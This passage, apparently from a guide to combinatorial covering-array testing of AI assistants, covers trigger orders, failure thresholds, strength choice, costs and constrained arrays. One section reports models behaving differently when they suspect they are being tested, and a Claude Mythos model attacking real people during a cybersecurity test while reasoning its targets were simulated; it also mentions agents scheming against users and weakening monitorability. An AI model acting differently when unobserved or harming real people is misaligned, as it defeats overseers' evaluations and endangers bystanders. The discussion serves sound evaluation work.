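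Epidemiologists call a trigger with no unnecessary parts a minimal sufficient cause, and circuit designers call it a prime implicant (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012, *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*). In one of the paper's examples, with binary factors x, y and z, the outcome occurs in cells 001, 010, 101, 110 and 111. Four pairs of levels force the outcome, and no single level does: y without z, z without y, x with y, and x with z. The outcome in 111 could be due to x with y or to x with z, and it is impossible to tell which, even from complete data. The tester needs strength 2 in either case, although the formula for the outcome, y + z − 2yz + xyz, has a three-way term.

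A list of failing cells leaves the trigger order less certain when the tester does not know the results of the other cells. A single failing cell of the assistant could have a trigger with one to ten parts. Each passing cell narrows this down, because the levels it shares with the failing cell cannot contain a trigger. Treating all untested cells as failures gives the lowest possible trigger order, and treating them as passes gives the highest. If the two differ, the tester needs more tests. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo describe this difficulty in earlier work on bug reports for a web browser and a web server. Some reports did not make clear which conditions were necessary, so the researchers counted cautiously and may have overstated the highest FTFI numbers.

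Different prompts in the same cell may fail for different reasons, so noisy failure rates need a further check. VanderWeele and Richardson show that a positive three-way term does not prove that any failure needs all three conditions. Their stricter test checks whether the failure rate with all three conditions present exceeds the sum of the three rates with exactly one missing. Suppose the assistant fails on 40% of prompts with all three present, and on 10%, 12% and 9% with one missing. Any prompt that fails with all three and would still fail without one of them is counted in at least one of the smaller rates. Those rates add up to 31%, so at least 9% of prompts must fail only when all three conditions are present, and catching those failures requires strength 3. If the rate with all three were 25%, the test would be inconclusive.

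Real data can easily fail to establish a three-part cause. VanderWeele and Richardson print figures from a study of bladder cancer in which smokers with two particular genetic variants had 6.3 times the odds of the disease compared with people who had none of the three factors. The odds ratios for people with exactly two factors were 1.3, 2.6 and 3.4, which add up to 7.3. If we treat these as ratios of rates, which is reasonable for a rare disease, the data do not establish a three-part cause because 6.3 is less than 7.3. Taken at face value, the same estimates would establish one if we could assume that none of the three factors ever protects against the disease.

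### When failure is a matter of degree

The threshold can change the trigger order even when the failure rates stay the same. Suppose that an assistant has these rates:

| | Neither a tool nor a long prompt | Long prompt only | Tool only | Tool and long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Spanish | 12% | 15% | 35% | 60% |

With a threshold of 10%, every Spanish cell fails and no English cell does, so Spanish alone is the trigger and strength 1 is enough. At 30%, the trigger is Spanish with a tool, which requires strength 2. At 50%, the trigger also includes the long prompt, which requires strength 3. For the ten-factor assistant, the smallest arrays at these strengths have 4, 24 and 100 tests. The statistical order is 3 at all three thresholds, with a three-way term of 21 percentage points.

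The question is meaningless if the threshold is at or below the ordinary failure rate. CrowdStrike measured failure rates for DeepSeek-R1 of about 19% without the politically sensitive words and just under 30% with them. If those averages held in every cell, every cell would count as a failure at a threshold of 15%, and the trigger order would be 0. At 25%, only the cells with the words would count as failures, and at 40%, none would.

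The threshold should therefore be the lowest failure rate that the developer would act on. Low thresholds tend to allow a lower strength, but they include failures that a single prompt will usually miss, so each combination needs more prompts.

The threshold for a failure rate is different from a cutoff for the size of a term. Qin, Wang and colleagues keep only terms above a tenth of their normalisation scale, which is a sensible way to separate structure from noise. But a term below this cutoff could still raise a cell's failure rate from 29% to 31%, and so change the trigger order at a threshold of 30%.

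### Conditions that nobody listed

The search for triggers covers only the factors on the tester's list. If a failure also requires an unlisted condition that never occurs during testing, every array misses it, even the full set of 1,048,576 cells. Raising the strength doesn't help, because it only adds combinations of the listed factors.

If the unlisted condition varies between tests, the failure looks random. Suppose the assistant mishandles a Spanish order only when the customer's name contains an accent, and one test prompt in five has such a name. Tests that combine Spanish with the ordering system will then fail 20% of the time. If the tester adds accents to the list, the failure becomes a three-way one that occurs whenever all three conditions are present. VanderWeele and Richardson's models allow for such cases by pairing each listed combination with a background condition that the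 experimenter does not control.

Missing factors may explain why raising the strength helped little in one study of conventional software. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports tests of train-control programs with inserted faults. Arrays of strength 2 detected 52% of the faults on average, strength 3 detected 57% and strength 4 detected 60%. The researchers suggest that the faults may involve more factors than earlier studies had found, but also that tests might do better if they accounted for timing and system state. The small gains fit either explanation. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo had limited their conclusions to software that does not depend on complex sequences of events. When a higher strength finds few new failures, adding a factor may be a better use of the next tests than raising the strength again.

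For language models, an important unlisted condition is whether the model suspects that it is being tested. If a model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect this, and every test makes it suspicious, no covering array will reveal the failure.

There is evidence that suspicion of being tested affects what models do. Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2 using readouts of the model's internal state, and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% for its earlier model Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

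Suspicion could also cause failures in tests. During a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. That belief might be part of the trigger. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so the failure may not require that belief. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

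A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to handle than an accent in a name because the listed factors can influence it. A covering array produces unusual prompts, such as a hostile official asking for a table in Swahili on the thirtieth turn, which may look like tests. In one of VanderWeele and Richardson's examples, x and y together bring about z, and z alone decides the outcome. An experiment that varies only x and y finds a two-part cause, but the cause has one part once z is on the list. Similarly, a combination of language and tool might seem to trigger a failure directly when it only makes the model suspicious, and the suspicion causes the failure.

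A tester cannot set a model's beliefs directly, but can vary the cues that affect them, such as whether names, files and web addresses look real. Adding these cues as an eleventh factor requires few extra tests by itself, but raising the trigger order requires more. A failure that occurs only with Spanish, a tool and realistic cues together depends on three factors, so a tester who had planned on strength 2 now needs strength 3.

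The tester must also check that the cues worked, because a test listed in the array as "no suspicion" may still make the model suspicious. One way is to read the model's written reasoning after each test, but this may become less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

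## Choosing a strength when the order is uncertain

A tester cannot know the trigger order of undiscovered failures. Past failures from the same system or similar ones can suggest what share of failures need one condition, two conditions, three and so on, which gives a probability distribution over trigger orders. The tester can then estimate how many more failures a higher strength would catch and decide whether they are worth the extra tests.

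### The record from conventional software

The best-known figures come from the 2004 study by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, who analysed 329 error reports from a large data-management system that NASA was developing. According to Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's summary, 67% of the failures needed only one condition, 93% at most two and 98% at most three. So 67% of the failures were of order 1, 26% of order 2, 5% of order 3 and 2% of higher order.

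The 2004 paper compares these reports with earlier data. Of 342 recalls of medical devices controlled by software, 109 included enough detail to count the conditions needed to cause the failure. Only three of those failures needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four. In a web browser and a web server, more than 70% of failures needed one or two conditions. No failure in any of these data sets needed more than six.

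The share of flaws found by testing all pairs differs considerably between kinds of software. Such testing would have found 97% of the medical-device flaws. In a planning program for a NASA spacecraft, it found over 80% of the flaws in the plans but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo suggest testing one order above the highest seen. For example, if no failure in a long history of similar applications needed more than four conditions, they suggest covering all five-way combinations. For demanding uses, they recommend strengths from 4 to 6. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page last updated in 2024, still recommends this range but warns that testing at these strengths does not guarantee finding every defect.

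A fixed budget also limits how many levels each factor can have. An array of strength t with v levels per factor needs at least v<sup>t</sup> tests, so N tests allow at most about N<sup>1/t</sup> levels. With 1,000 tests, the limit is 31 levels at strength 2, ten at strength 3, five at strength 4 and three at strength 5. These limits are optimistic, because the best arrays for the ten-factor assistant have about twice v<sup>t</sup> rows at strengths 4 and 5. Using 500 instead of 1,000 in the calculation is more realistic and gives four levels at strength 4 and three at strength 5. A team with 1,000 tests could therefore keep the assistant's four levels and stop at strength 4, or merge two levels of each factor and reach strength 5. Merging can hide failures. If the team treats Hindi and Swahili as one level, a test may use only Hindi and miss a failure in Swahili.

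### What a sample cannot rule out

If no failure in a sample exceeded order t, some future failures still might. Suppose that a share q of all failures have a higher order. The chance that n independent failures include none of them is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on q:

q = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, or about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. None of the 109 medical-device recalls exceeded order 4, so the limit on the share above 4 is 2.7%. None of the 329 NASA reports exceeded order 6, so the limit on the share above 6 is 0.9%. A team that has traced only 20 failures of its own assistant, and found none above order 3, cannot rule out that 14% of failures are above order 3. To lower that limit to 1%, the team would need to trace 299 failures and find none above order 3.

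The same approach works when a few failures exceed the order in question. Three of the 109 recalls (2.8%) needed more than two conditions, but the 95% upper limit on that share is about 7%.

These limits assume that the failures are independent and resemble the ones still to come. Fifty reports of the same fault count as one failure. The medical-device sample also leaves out the 233 recalls with too little information. If failures that require many conditions are harder to describe, which seems plausible, those recalls may have had higher orders than the rest.

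### Why high orders are under-recorded

People who use or test a system encounter a particular small combination much more often than a particular large one. If each of the assistant's levels is equally common, a particular two-way combination appears in one prompt out of 16 and a particular four-way combination in one out of 256. The four-way trigger therefore has one-sixteenth as many chances to cause a failure that someone will report.

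A tester can correct for this by dividing each share by the chance of noticing a trigger of that order, then rescaling the results to total 100%. That chance depends on what the record counts. If it counts every failing prompt, the chance for order s is 4<sup>−s</sup>. If it counts each distinct trigger once, the chance after n random prompts is 1 − (1 − 4<sup>−s</sup>)<sup>n</sup>, which approaches 1 as n grows. The next table applies both corrections to the NASA shares, as if they had come from random prompts to the assistant and the last 2% were all of order 4.

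| Trigger order | Recorded share | Corrected, if every failing prompt counts | Corrected, distinct triggers after 30 prompts | Corrected, distinct triggers after 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 18% | 52% | 66% |
| 2 | 26% | 27% | 24% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | 34% | 14% | 3% |

The correction is large for a log of incidents and small for a list of distinct bugs after long testing. It also affects the 3/n limit. If 109 observed incidents all had order 2, up to 2.7% of incidents could still have order 5. Because a five-way trigger comes up only 1/64 as often as a two-way one, five-way triggers could make up nearly two thirds of all the triggers in the system.

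Whether to use the corrected shares depends on which harm matters most. A trigger that seldom appears in testing may also seldom appear after release, and so do less damage in total. If users behave like the people who produced the record, the recorded incidents already show which orders cause the most failures. The corrected shares matter more when a single failure would do serious harm, when attackers search for rare combinations, or when the product is about to reach users with different habits.

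Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found that failures in the systems still under development needed more conditions than those in released products, although they had expected rare combinations to dominate once developers had fixed the easy bugs. They caution that this comparison covers only a few systems. In *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, Kacker and Kuhn (2016) explain the general pattern with a model based on how many conditions programmers put in the branches of their code and what proportion of t-way combinations testing has already reached. The model closely reproduces the recorded shares.

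### Coverage beyond the guaranteed strength

An array of strength t also includes many larger combinations, so raising the strength gains less than the shares suggest. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues show in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* that when each factor has v levels, the array includes at least 1/v of the combinations of size t + 1. For any t factors, the array includes all v<sup>t</sup> combinations of their levels. Adding another factor cannot reduce the number of different combinations, so the array includes at least v<sup>t</sup> of the v<sup>t+1</sup> possible combinations for any t + 1 factors. With four levels, this is at least a quarter.

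Longer arrays include more of the larger combinations. If the assistant's tests are random rows, 102 of them (the random-row bound for strength 2) include a given three-way combination with probability 1 − (63/64)<sup>102</sup>, or 80%. With 569 rows, the bound for strength 3, they include a given four-way combination with probability 89%. The chance of missing a combination one size larger than the strength t is roughly the number of t-way combinations raised to the power −1/v. For strength 2 that is 720<sup>−1/4</sup>, or 19%, close to the exact 20%.

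The smallest published arrays repeat fewer combinations, so they contain fewer extra ones. The next table compares four arrays. The last column uses the recorded NASA shares, again counting the last 2% as order 4, and assumes a failure always occurs when its trigger is present.

| Array for the assistant | Tests | Three-way combinations included | Four-way combinations included | Failures caught |
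|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 2, smallest published | 24 | 25–37.5% | 6–9% | 94.4–95.1% |
| Strength 2, random-row bound | 102 | 80% | 33% | 97.7% |
| Strength 3, smallest published | 100 | 100% | 25–39% | 98.5–98.8% |
| Strength 3, random-row bound | 569 | 100% | 89% | 99.8% |

Based on the NASA shares alone, going from strength 2 to strength 3 should catch another 5% of failures. With random-row arrays, the gain is only 2.1 percentage points, for 467 more tests. With the smallest arrays, it is 3.4 to 4.4 points, for 76 more tests. A team that can run about 100 tests does better with the smallest strength-3 array than with the random-row strength-2 array.

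Experiments on conventional software also show diminishing returns. In *On Use of Coverage Metrics in Assessing Effectiveness of Combinatorial Test Designs*, Czerwonka (2013) generated 100 arrays at each strength for four Windows utilities and measured how much of the code they ran. For the file-comparison program, the median array had 81 tests at strength 2, 405 at strength 3, 1,250 at strength 4 and 3,607 at strength 5, but the best array at each strength reached 68.09% of the program's branches. For the program that sets file attributes, the best result rose until strength 4. Running a branch does not necessarily expose a fault in it, so branch coverage is only an indirect measure of how many failures an array would find.

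*Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2014) reports a more direct test, in which one strength-5 array detected every fault that researchers had planted in a program, including some of order 9. Qin, Cui and colleagues compared 295,624 test suites and found that the share of value combinations a suite covers is a valid predictor of how many faults it detects. Both results suggest that incidental coverage is useful in practice, although it does not guarantee that a suite covers any particular trigger.

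### Weighing extra tests against missed failures

These figures lead to a simple decision rule. Raising the strength is worthwhile if

extra tests × cost per test < expected number of triggers × harm per missed trigger × extra share caught.

To calculate the extra share of triggers caught, the tester multiplies each order's share of triggers by the increase in the chance that the array includes a trigger of that order, then adds the results. The chance of inclusion is 100% for orders up to the array's guaranteed strength.

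Suppose the developer expects ten distinct triggers among the assistant's factors and each test costs $5, including the time to judge the answer. The first two rows below show the rule's results with the smallest published arrays and the recorded NASA shares. In the third row, 2.7% of triggers have order 5, the highest share consistent with the 109 medical-device recalls.

| Step | Extra tests | Extra cost | Extra triggers caught, out of ten | Worthwhile if a missed trigger costs more than |
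|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 2 to 3 | 76 | $380 | 0.34–0.44 | $860–$1,100 |
| Strength 3 to 4 | 408 | $2,040 | 0.12–0.15 | $14,000–$17,000 |
| Strength 4 to 5 | 1,536 | $7,680 | 0.14–0.20 | $38,000–$56,000 |

Strength 2 may be enough for a shopping assistant that occasionally formats a list badly. If a missed failure could lead to a wrong dose of medicine, even strength 5 is worth the extra tests. The advice to test one order above the highest seen makes sense for failures that could cause serious harm, but not for all failures.

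The choice of strength is sensitive to the share of triggers at each order. With the corrected shares for distinct triggers after 30 prompts, 14% of triggers have order 4, and going from strength 3 to 4 becomes worthwhile when a missed trigger costs about $1,900 to $2,400, instead of $14,000 or more. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's 2014 paper illustrates the choice of strength with shares of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% for orders 1 to 4. These shares would roughly double the gain from strength 3, to between 7 and 9 percentage points. Time spent tracing past failures to their triggers can therefore be as valuable as time spent on more tests.

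Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues suggest that further testing may not be cost-effective if the existing tests include more than 75% of the combinations of the next size. For three-way combinations, the 102 random-row tests for the assistant pass this threshold, and the 24-row array is far below it. The threshold doesn't account for harm, so the remaining 20% of combinations may still be worth testing if a missed failure would be very harmful.

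### Stopping between two strengths

A tester can choose a level of coverage between two complete strengths, such as all pairs and most three-way combinations. "Most" can refer to the share of all combinations of levels that the tests include, or to the share of factor groups that have every combination included. In a small example from Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, four tests of four two-level factors include 19 of the 24 possible pairs of levels (79%), but only two of the six pairs of factors have all their combinations (33%). They also measured a set of over 7,000 tests that engineers had written by hand for spacecraft software with 82 factors, and found that it included every combination for only 82% of the pairs of factors. A team with a large existing collection of prompts should therefore measure what it covers before writing new ones, and may need only a few additions.

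In *Partial Covering Arrays*, Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues (2016) calculate how many rows each kind of partial coverage needs. For the first kind, suppose the tester wants all 64 combinations of levels to appear for at least 95% of the groups of three factors. With N random rows, the chance that a particular group misses at least one combination is at most 64 × (63/64)<sup>N</sup>. This bound falls below 5% at 455 rows, so some array of that length leaves at most 5% of the groups incomplete.

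This calculation does not depend on the number of factors. Complete coverage becomes harder as the number of groups grows, but the proportion of incomplete groups stays the same. For ten factors, the partial bound is 455 rows and the complete random-row bound is 569, a saving of 20%. For 100 factors, the complete bound rises to 1,026 rows, while the partial bound is still 455. More structured rows reduce the partial bound to about 370, or to 329 when the number of levels is a prime or prime power, as four is.

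For the assistant, these 455 rows leave an average of about six of the 7,680 three-way combinations uncovered. Because the array is random, any combination could be left out, so the tester should list the missed ones and check that none is of particular concern.

The second kind of partial coverage treats all groups of factors alike but lets each miss a few combinations. For the assistant, 282 rows are enough to include at least 61 of the 64 combinations for every group of three factors. Sarkar and colleagues show that if each group may miss up to v(t − 1) − 1 combinations (seven of the 64 here), the number of rows grows in proportion to v<sup>t−1</sup> × log k, instead of the v<sup>t</sup> × log k in the general bounds for complete coverage.

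All these figures are upper bounds from probabilistic arguments, so they are comparable only with the bound for complete arrays derived the same way. Covering every combination of even one group of three factors takes 64 rows, so a partial array for the assistant could save at most 36 tests compared with the best published complete array, which has 100. For ten factors, this saving is hardly worthwhile unless each test is expensive. Partial arrays are more useful with hundreds of factors or at higher strengths, where nobody has found such compact complete arrays.

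### Whether the software figures apply to language models

There appears to be no published distribution of trigger orders for language-model failures. The closest studies, from 2025 and 2026, measure something slightly different and suggest different conclusions.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) suggests that failures tend to have low interaction orders. It tests models on mathematics problems made from templates in which only the numbers change, and finds that most failures come from a small subset of the numbers. If one number in one template is enough to make the model fail repeatedly, the failure has order 1 within that template, or order 2 if the template counts as a factor. But the problems vary few conditions, so they could not reveal many high-order failures.

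The picture-question tests by Wan and Wang suggest higher orders. They replayed 64 different strength-2 arrays on their recorded answers, using the four-factor description of their joint tests. If one or two settings of type or severity were enough to make a question fail, every array would catch it. The least successful array missed 59% of the affected questions for one Qwen model and 53% for the other, so at least those shares failed only when three or four settings were combined.

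In the NASA data only 7% of failures needed more than two conditions, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Wan and Wang included only questions that had passed every test that changed just the picture or just the text, which removed many low-order failures. Dropping the single-condition failures from the NASA data raises the share above order 2 from 7% to 21%. This is still well below half, but Wan and Wang's screening also removed some two-condition failures, such as those caused by a severe blur. Their result shows that these models have high-order failures, but it doesn't measure how common they are among all failures.

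*TestifAI* reports that tests with one or two changes can predict a model's average accuracy under three or four changes, with an error below 7%. The failures may still have trigger orders above two. In one of the paper's examples, three changes act independently and leave the model correct 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. All three together leave it correct 50.4% of the time, which is the product of those three rates. If the developer's threshold is a failure rate of 45%, no pair of changes reaches it but all three together do, so the trigger order is 3.

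Qin, Wang and colleagues found that the top 3–5% of joint effects between words were enough to reproduce a model's output closely. They also found that effects involving many words were the most likely to change after trivial edits to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". These orders are statistical, so they cannot be used directly to choose the strength. But the instability suggests that a high-order failure found with one wording may disappear with another, which would make its trigger order harder to establish.

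Other recent studies vary several conditions without reporting how many each failure needs. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies factors separately to find when AI agents scheme against their users or developers. *STELLAR* (2026) searches for failures in language-model applications and compares its search with a method that covers four-way combinations. Four was a practical compromise, because the full set of combinations was too large to cover.

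Kacker and Kuhn's model explains the low orders in conventional software partly by the number of conditions in each branch of the code. Programmers seldom write a branch that depends on seven conditions at once. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from training, and nothing comparable limits how many features of a prompt can act together. The software shares are a reasonable first guess for a team with no data of its own, but they deserve little weight for this reason.

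One way to do this is to treat the NASA shares as a small number of imaginary failures and add the team's own. Suppose a team counts the NASA shares as ten failures, then traces 20 real failures of its assistant and finds six of order 1, seven of order 2, five of order 3 and two of order 4. The combined shares are 42%, 32%, 18% and 7%. Under the same assumptions as before, going from strength 3 to strength 4 is now worthwhile if a missed trigger costs more than about $3,700 to $4,600. The weight of ten is a judgement, and it matters less with each failure the team traces. A team that raises the strength in stages can update the shares after each stage.

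## Unequal factors and forbidden combinations

The array sizes so far assume that every factor has four levels and that all combinations of levels are allowed. But a company may support ten languages and only two answer formats, and some settings cannot occur together. Both facts change the number of tests an array needs, and the usual ways of handling them can weaken the guarantee.

### Factors with different numbers of levels

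A *mixed-level array* is a covering array whose factors have different numbers of levels. It needs at least as many tests as the product of the t largest level counts, for the same reason that an array whose factors all have v levels needs at least v<sup>t</sup>.

Suppose the assistant has ten languages, five topics, four prompt lengths, four tool settings, three user roles, three conversation turns, and two levels for each of the other four factors. Testing it then takes at least 10 × 5 = 50 tests at strength 2, 200 at strength 3 and 800 at strength 4. This version has 115,200 cells, about a ninth as many as the version with ten four-level factors, and 589 pairs of levels instead of 720. But 24 tests are enough for the four-level version at strength 2, less than half as many as this one needs.

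Most of the required tests are due to language. Random testing needs 217 rows to bring the average number of missed pairs just below 1, compared with 102 for the four-level version, and almost all of the expected misses involve language. The tester could give each of the six smaller factors four levels without changing any of the three minimums, although the actual array would probably grow somewhat.

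Published arrays show how close the product-rule minimum is to the actual number of tests. In *Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing for Software*, Kuhn and Okun tested a module of TCAS, the system that warns aircraft of possible collisions. The module has two factors with ten levels, one with four, two with three and seven with two, which Kuhn (2011) confirms in *Introduction to Combinatorial Testing*. These levels give 460,800 cells, twice the total that Kuhn and Okun state. The next table compares TCAS with Kuhn's pizza-order example and two cases from Kuhn and colleagues: the settings of an Android phone and ten four-level factors. Each entry gives the number of tests, with the minimum in brackets.

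| System | Levels | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 4 | Strength 5 | Strength 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 10, 10, 4, 3, 3 and seven 2s | 100 (100) | 405 (400) | 1,375 (1,200) | 4,220 (3,600) | 10,902 (7,200) |
| Pizza order | 6, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 32 (30) | 150 (120) | 570 (480) | 2,413 (1,920) | 8,330 (7,680) |
| Android phone | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 29 (25) | 137 (100) | 625 (400) | 2,532 (1,600) | 9,168 (6,400) |
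| Ten equal factors | ten 4s | 30 (16) | 151 (64) | 657 (256) | | |

For the three systems with unequal factors, the arrays have at most 58% more tests than the minimum. Arrays for ten equal factors have about 2 to 2.5 times the minimum. The product is therefore a good planning figure when a few factors have many more levels than the rest. If the ratios for TCAS and the pizza order also hold for the ten-language assistant, it needs about 200 to 250 tests at strength 3 and 920 to 950 at strength 4.

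Kuhn's slides also give slightly larger figures for TCAS, 156, 461, 1,450, 4,309 and 11,094, which count test cases rather than array rows. Kuhn and Okun used a program called a model checker to work out the correct output for each row. Some rows left a factor open, so the program could fill it in with different values and produce several tests with different outputs.

The tested versions of the module contained 38 distinct planted faults. The tests for strength 2 found 20, those for strength 3 found 28, and those for strength 4 found 34. Finding the last four also required the 4,309 tests for strength 5.

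The choice of generator can matter more than the gap between the minimum and the best array. Kuhn compares five programs on TCAS. At strength 3, NIST's IPOG produced 400 tests, the minimum, while another produced 9,158. At strength 6, that second program produced 1,070,048 tests, more than twice the number of cells.

### Merging levels

The direct way to reduce the number of tests is to merge levels of the largest factor. If the tester sorts the ten languages into four groups, topic becomes the largest factor, and the minimum falls from 50 to 20 tests at strength 2, from 200 to 80 at strength 3 and from 800 to 320 at strength 4. The array then guarantees coverage only for each group, not for each language, so it can miss a failure in one of the merged languages.

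The tester can recover part of the loss by rotating the languages within each group. With groups of three, three, two and two languages, each group gets 20 tests, one for each pairing of the five topics and four tool settings, for a total of 80. The tester numbers the topics, the tool settings and the languages within each group from 0. For each test, the tester adds the topic number to the tool number, divides by the size of the group, and uses the remainder to pick the language. Every language then appears with every topic and with every tool setting. The tests lose only the three-way guarantee, since they include 40% of the 200 combinations of language, topic and tool setting.

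For conventional software, the specification often shows which values should be treated alike. Kuhn and colleagues describe a program that controls access by time of day, day of the week and three yes-or-no conditions. The rules change at 9 am and 5 pm, so any two times between those hours should give the same result. Programmers often make mistakes at such boundaries, so the example uses eight times: midnight at either end of the day, and the minute before, at and after each boundary. With seven days, this requires at least 56 tests at strength 2 and 224 at strength 4. Using one time from each of the three periods would lower these minimums to 21 and 84, but could miss a mistake at exactly 5 pm.

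No specification defines where a language model's behaviour changes, so a tester who merges languages into a group is guessing that they fail on the same tasks. The tester can check this by running a few identical tasks in every language of the group before building the array.

### Higher strength for some factors

Another way to save tests is to raise the strength only where strong interactions seem likely. A *variable-strength array*, also called a mixed-strength array, has a higher strength on some groups of factors than on others. *Designing Test Suites for Software Interaction Testing* (Cohen, 2004) developed a mathematical model of these arrays, built them with simulated annealing and gave the first known bounds on their sizes. One of Cohen's arrays has 27 tests for nine three-level and two two-level factors. It includes every pair, and every three-way combination within each of three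 groups of three factors. A single group has 27 combinations, so no smaller array is possible.

The team can use the traced failures to choose the groups. Suppose every three-way failure the team has found in the four-level assistant involves only language, topic, tool access, the user's role, the conversation turn and the operator's instructions. The team could use strength 3 for these six factors and strength 2 for everything else.

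That takes 64 tests, the fewest possible, because three factors with four levels each already have 64 combinations. Each test uses a different choice of three numbers x, y and z from the finite field with four elements, and each factor's level is a weighted sum of them. Two factors take all 16 pairs of levels if neither sum is a multiple of the other. The six factors in the group use the sums x, y, z, x + y + z, x + ay + bz and x + by + az, where a and b are the two elements of the field other than 0 and 1. Any three of these factors take all 64 combinations of levels. Not counting multiples, 15 other sums are available for the remaining four factors.

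Starting from four numbers instead of three gives 256 tests. The tester can choose 17 sums of these four numbers so that none is a combination of two others, which is enough to include every three-way combination of the ten factors. The tester can also choose five of the sums so that any four of them take all 256 combinations.

| Combinations included for ten four-level factors | Tests |
|---|---|
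| All pairs | 24 |
| All pairs, and all three-way combinations of six chosen factors | 64 |
| All three-way combinations | 100 |
| All three-way combinations, and all four-way combinations of five chosen factors | 256 |
| All four-way combinations | 508 |

The saving can be larger when factors have different numbers of values. In the ten-language version, prompt length, tool access and the user's role have 48 three-way combinations. Raising only these three factors to strength 3 leaves the minimum at 50 tests, compared with 200 if all ten are raised. But most of that saving comes from leaving out language, which may well be involved in the failures that matter.

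The algorithm in *Variable Strength Covering Arrays* (Raaphorst, 2013) builds an array one row at a time and guarantees that its size grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Some patterns of groups need even fewer tests. Suppose each turn of a conversation is a four-level factor, and the tester wants to cover all combinations of any three consecutive turns. The tester can write out the 64 combinations for the first three turns, then copy those three columns for turns 4 to 6, 7 to 9 and so on. Any three consecutive turns include each of the three original columns once, so 64 tests are enough for a conversation of any length.

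The Lovász Local Lemma, a theorem about avoiding many unlikely events at once, gives a more general result. Raaphorst uses the lemma to bound the number of tests for several patterns. If each group of t factors shares a factor with at most d other groups, about v<sup>t</sup> × (t ln v + ln(d + 1) + 1) tests are enough. This bound does not depend on the total number of factors, so with four levels, strength 3 and d = 20, it is 521 tests for ten factors or for a million. Most pairs of factors have no coverage guarantee under these patterns. If the tester also wants to cover every pair, the number of tests again grows with log k.

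Without a record of failures, the tester needs another way to choose the groups. In *Code-Aware Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Ahmed, Gargantini and colleagues (2019) changed one factor at a time and measured the share of the program's code that ran. They defined a factor's impact as the difference between the highest and lowest share, measured the impact of pairs the same way, and gave a higher strength to the factors that scored highest. In five case studies, this helped find faults that tests treating all factors equally had missed.

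For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the range of failure rates across a factor's levels. But ranking single factors by this range would miss a parity failure, such as the earlier mismatch between the user's language and the tool's. Measuring pairs of factors would reveal that failure, but not a three-factor version of it.

If the tester groups the wrong factors, the array is not guaranteed to cover the combination that triggers a failure. For example, Spanish, a hostile tone and a spreadsheet might together trigger a failure. Tone and attachment are outside the group of six, so the 64 tests may include as few as 16 of the 64 combinations of these three factors. The array could then have up to a 75% chance of missing the failure.

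The earlier assumptions of $5 per test and ten expected triggers, 5% of them three-way, allow a rough estimate of this risk's cost. Running 64 tests instead of 100 saves $180. If one three-way trigger in five lies outside the group, the tester expects to miss up to 0.075 more triggers. The saving is therefore sure to exceed the expected loss only if a missed trigger costs less than about $2,400. If it costs more, the team should use the full strength-3 array, or keep strength 3 for all factors and raise only the suspicious group to strength 4.

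### How constraints change the number of tests

A *constraint* is a rule that forbids certain combinations of levels, usually because they cannot occur. Constraints often increase the number of tests needed, even though they leave fewer combinations to cover.

Take the earlier example with three two-level factors, which needs four tests. Suppose the company always switches the tool on for English speakers, so English with the tool off is impossible. English must still appear with short and with long prompts, which takes two tests, both with the tool on. "Tool off" must also appear with both lengths, which takes two more tests, both in Spanish. None of these four tests has Spanish with the tool on, so the tester needs a fifth:

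| Language | Tool | Length |
|---|---|---|
| English | on | short |
| English | on | long |
| Spanish | off | short |
| Spanish | off | long |
| Spanish | on | short |

Constraints can also lower the minimum number of tests. Serra and colleagues start with five two-level factors, which need six tests. Forbidding level 1 of the fourth factor with level 0 of the fifth leaves the minimum at six. Also forbidding level 1 of the third factor with level 0 of the fifth reduces it to five, with the tests 11111, 10000, 01000, 00101 and 00011. Adding a similar rule for the second factor brings it back to six. Each rule removes one combination from the list to be covered, which can lower the minimum, but also limits how tightly the tester can pack the remaining combinations into tests, which can raise it.

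The effect of a constraint also depends on the factors it does not involve. Suppose an assistant has three safety filters and no more than one may be off at a time. Three tests, each with a different filter off, cover every permitted pair of settings. Adding the user's language as a factor with two levels doubles the minimum to six tests, because each filter must be off at least once in each language and no test can have two filters off.

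Kuhn and colleagues point out that constraints can also exclude combinations that a team considers unnecessary. This may reduce the number of tests, but the array no longer guarantees coverage of those combinations. If they can occur in use, users may be the first to encounter any failures they cause.

### Implied constraints and deleted tests

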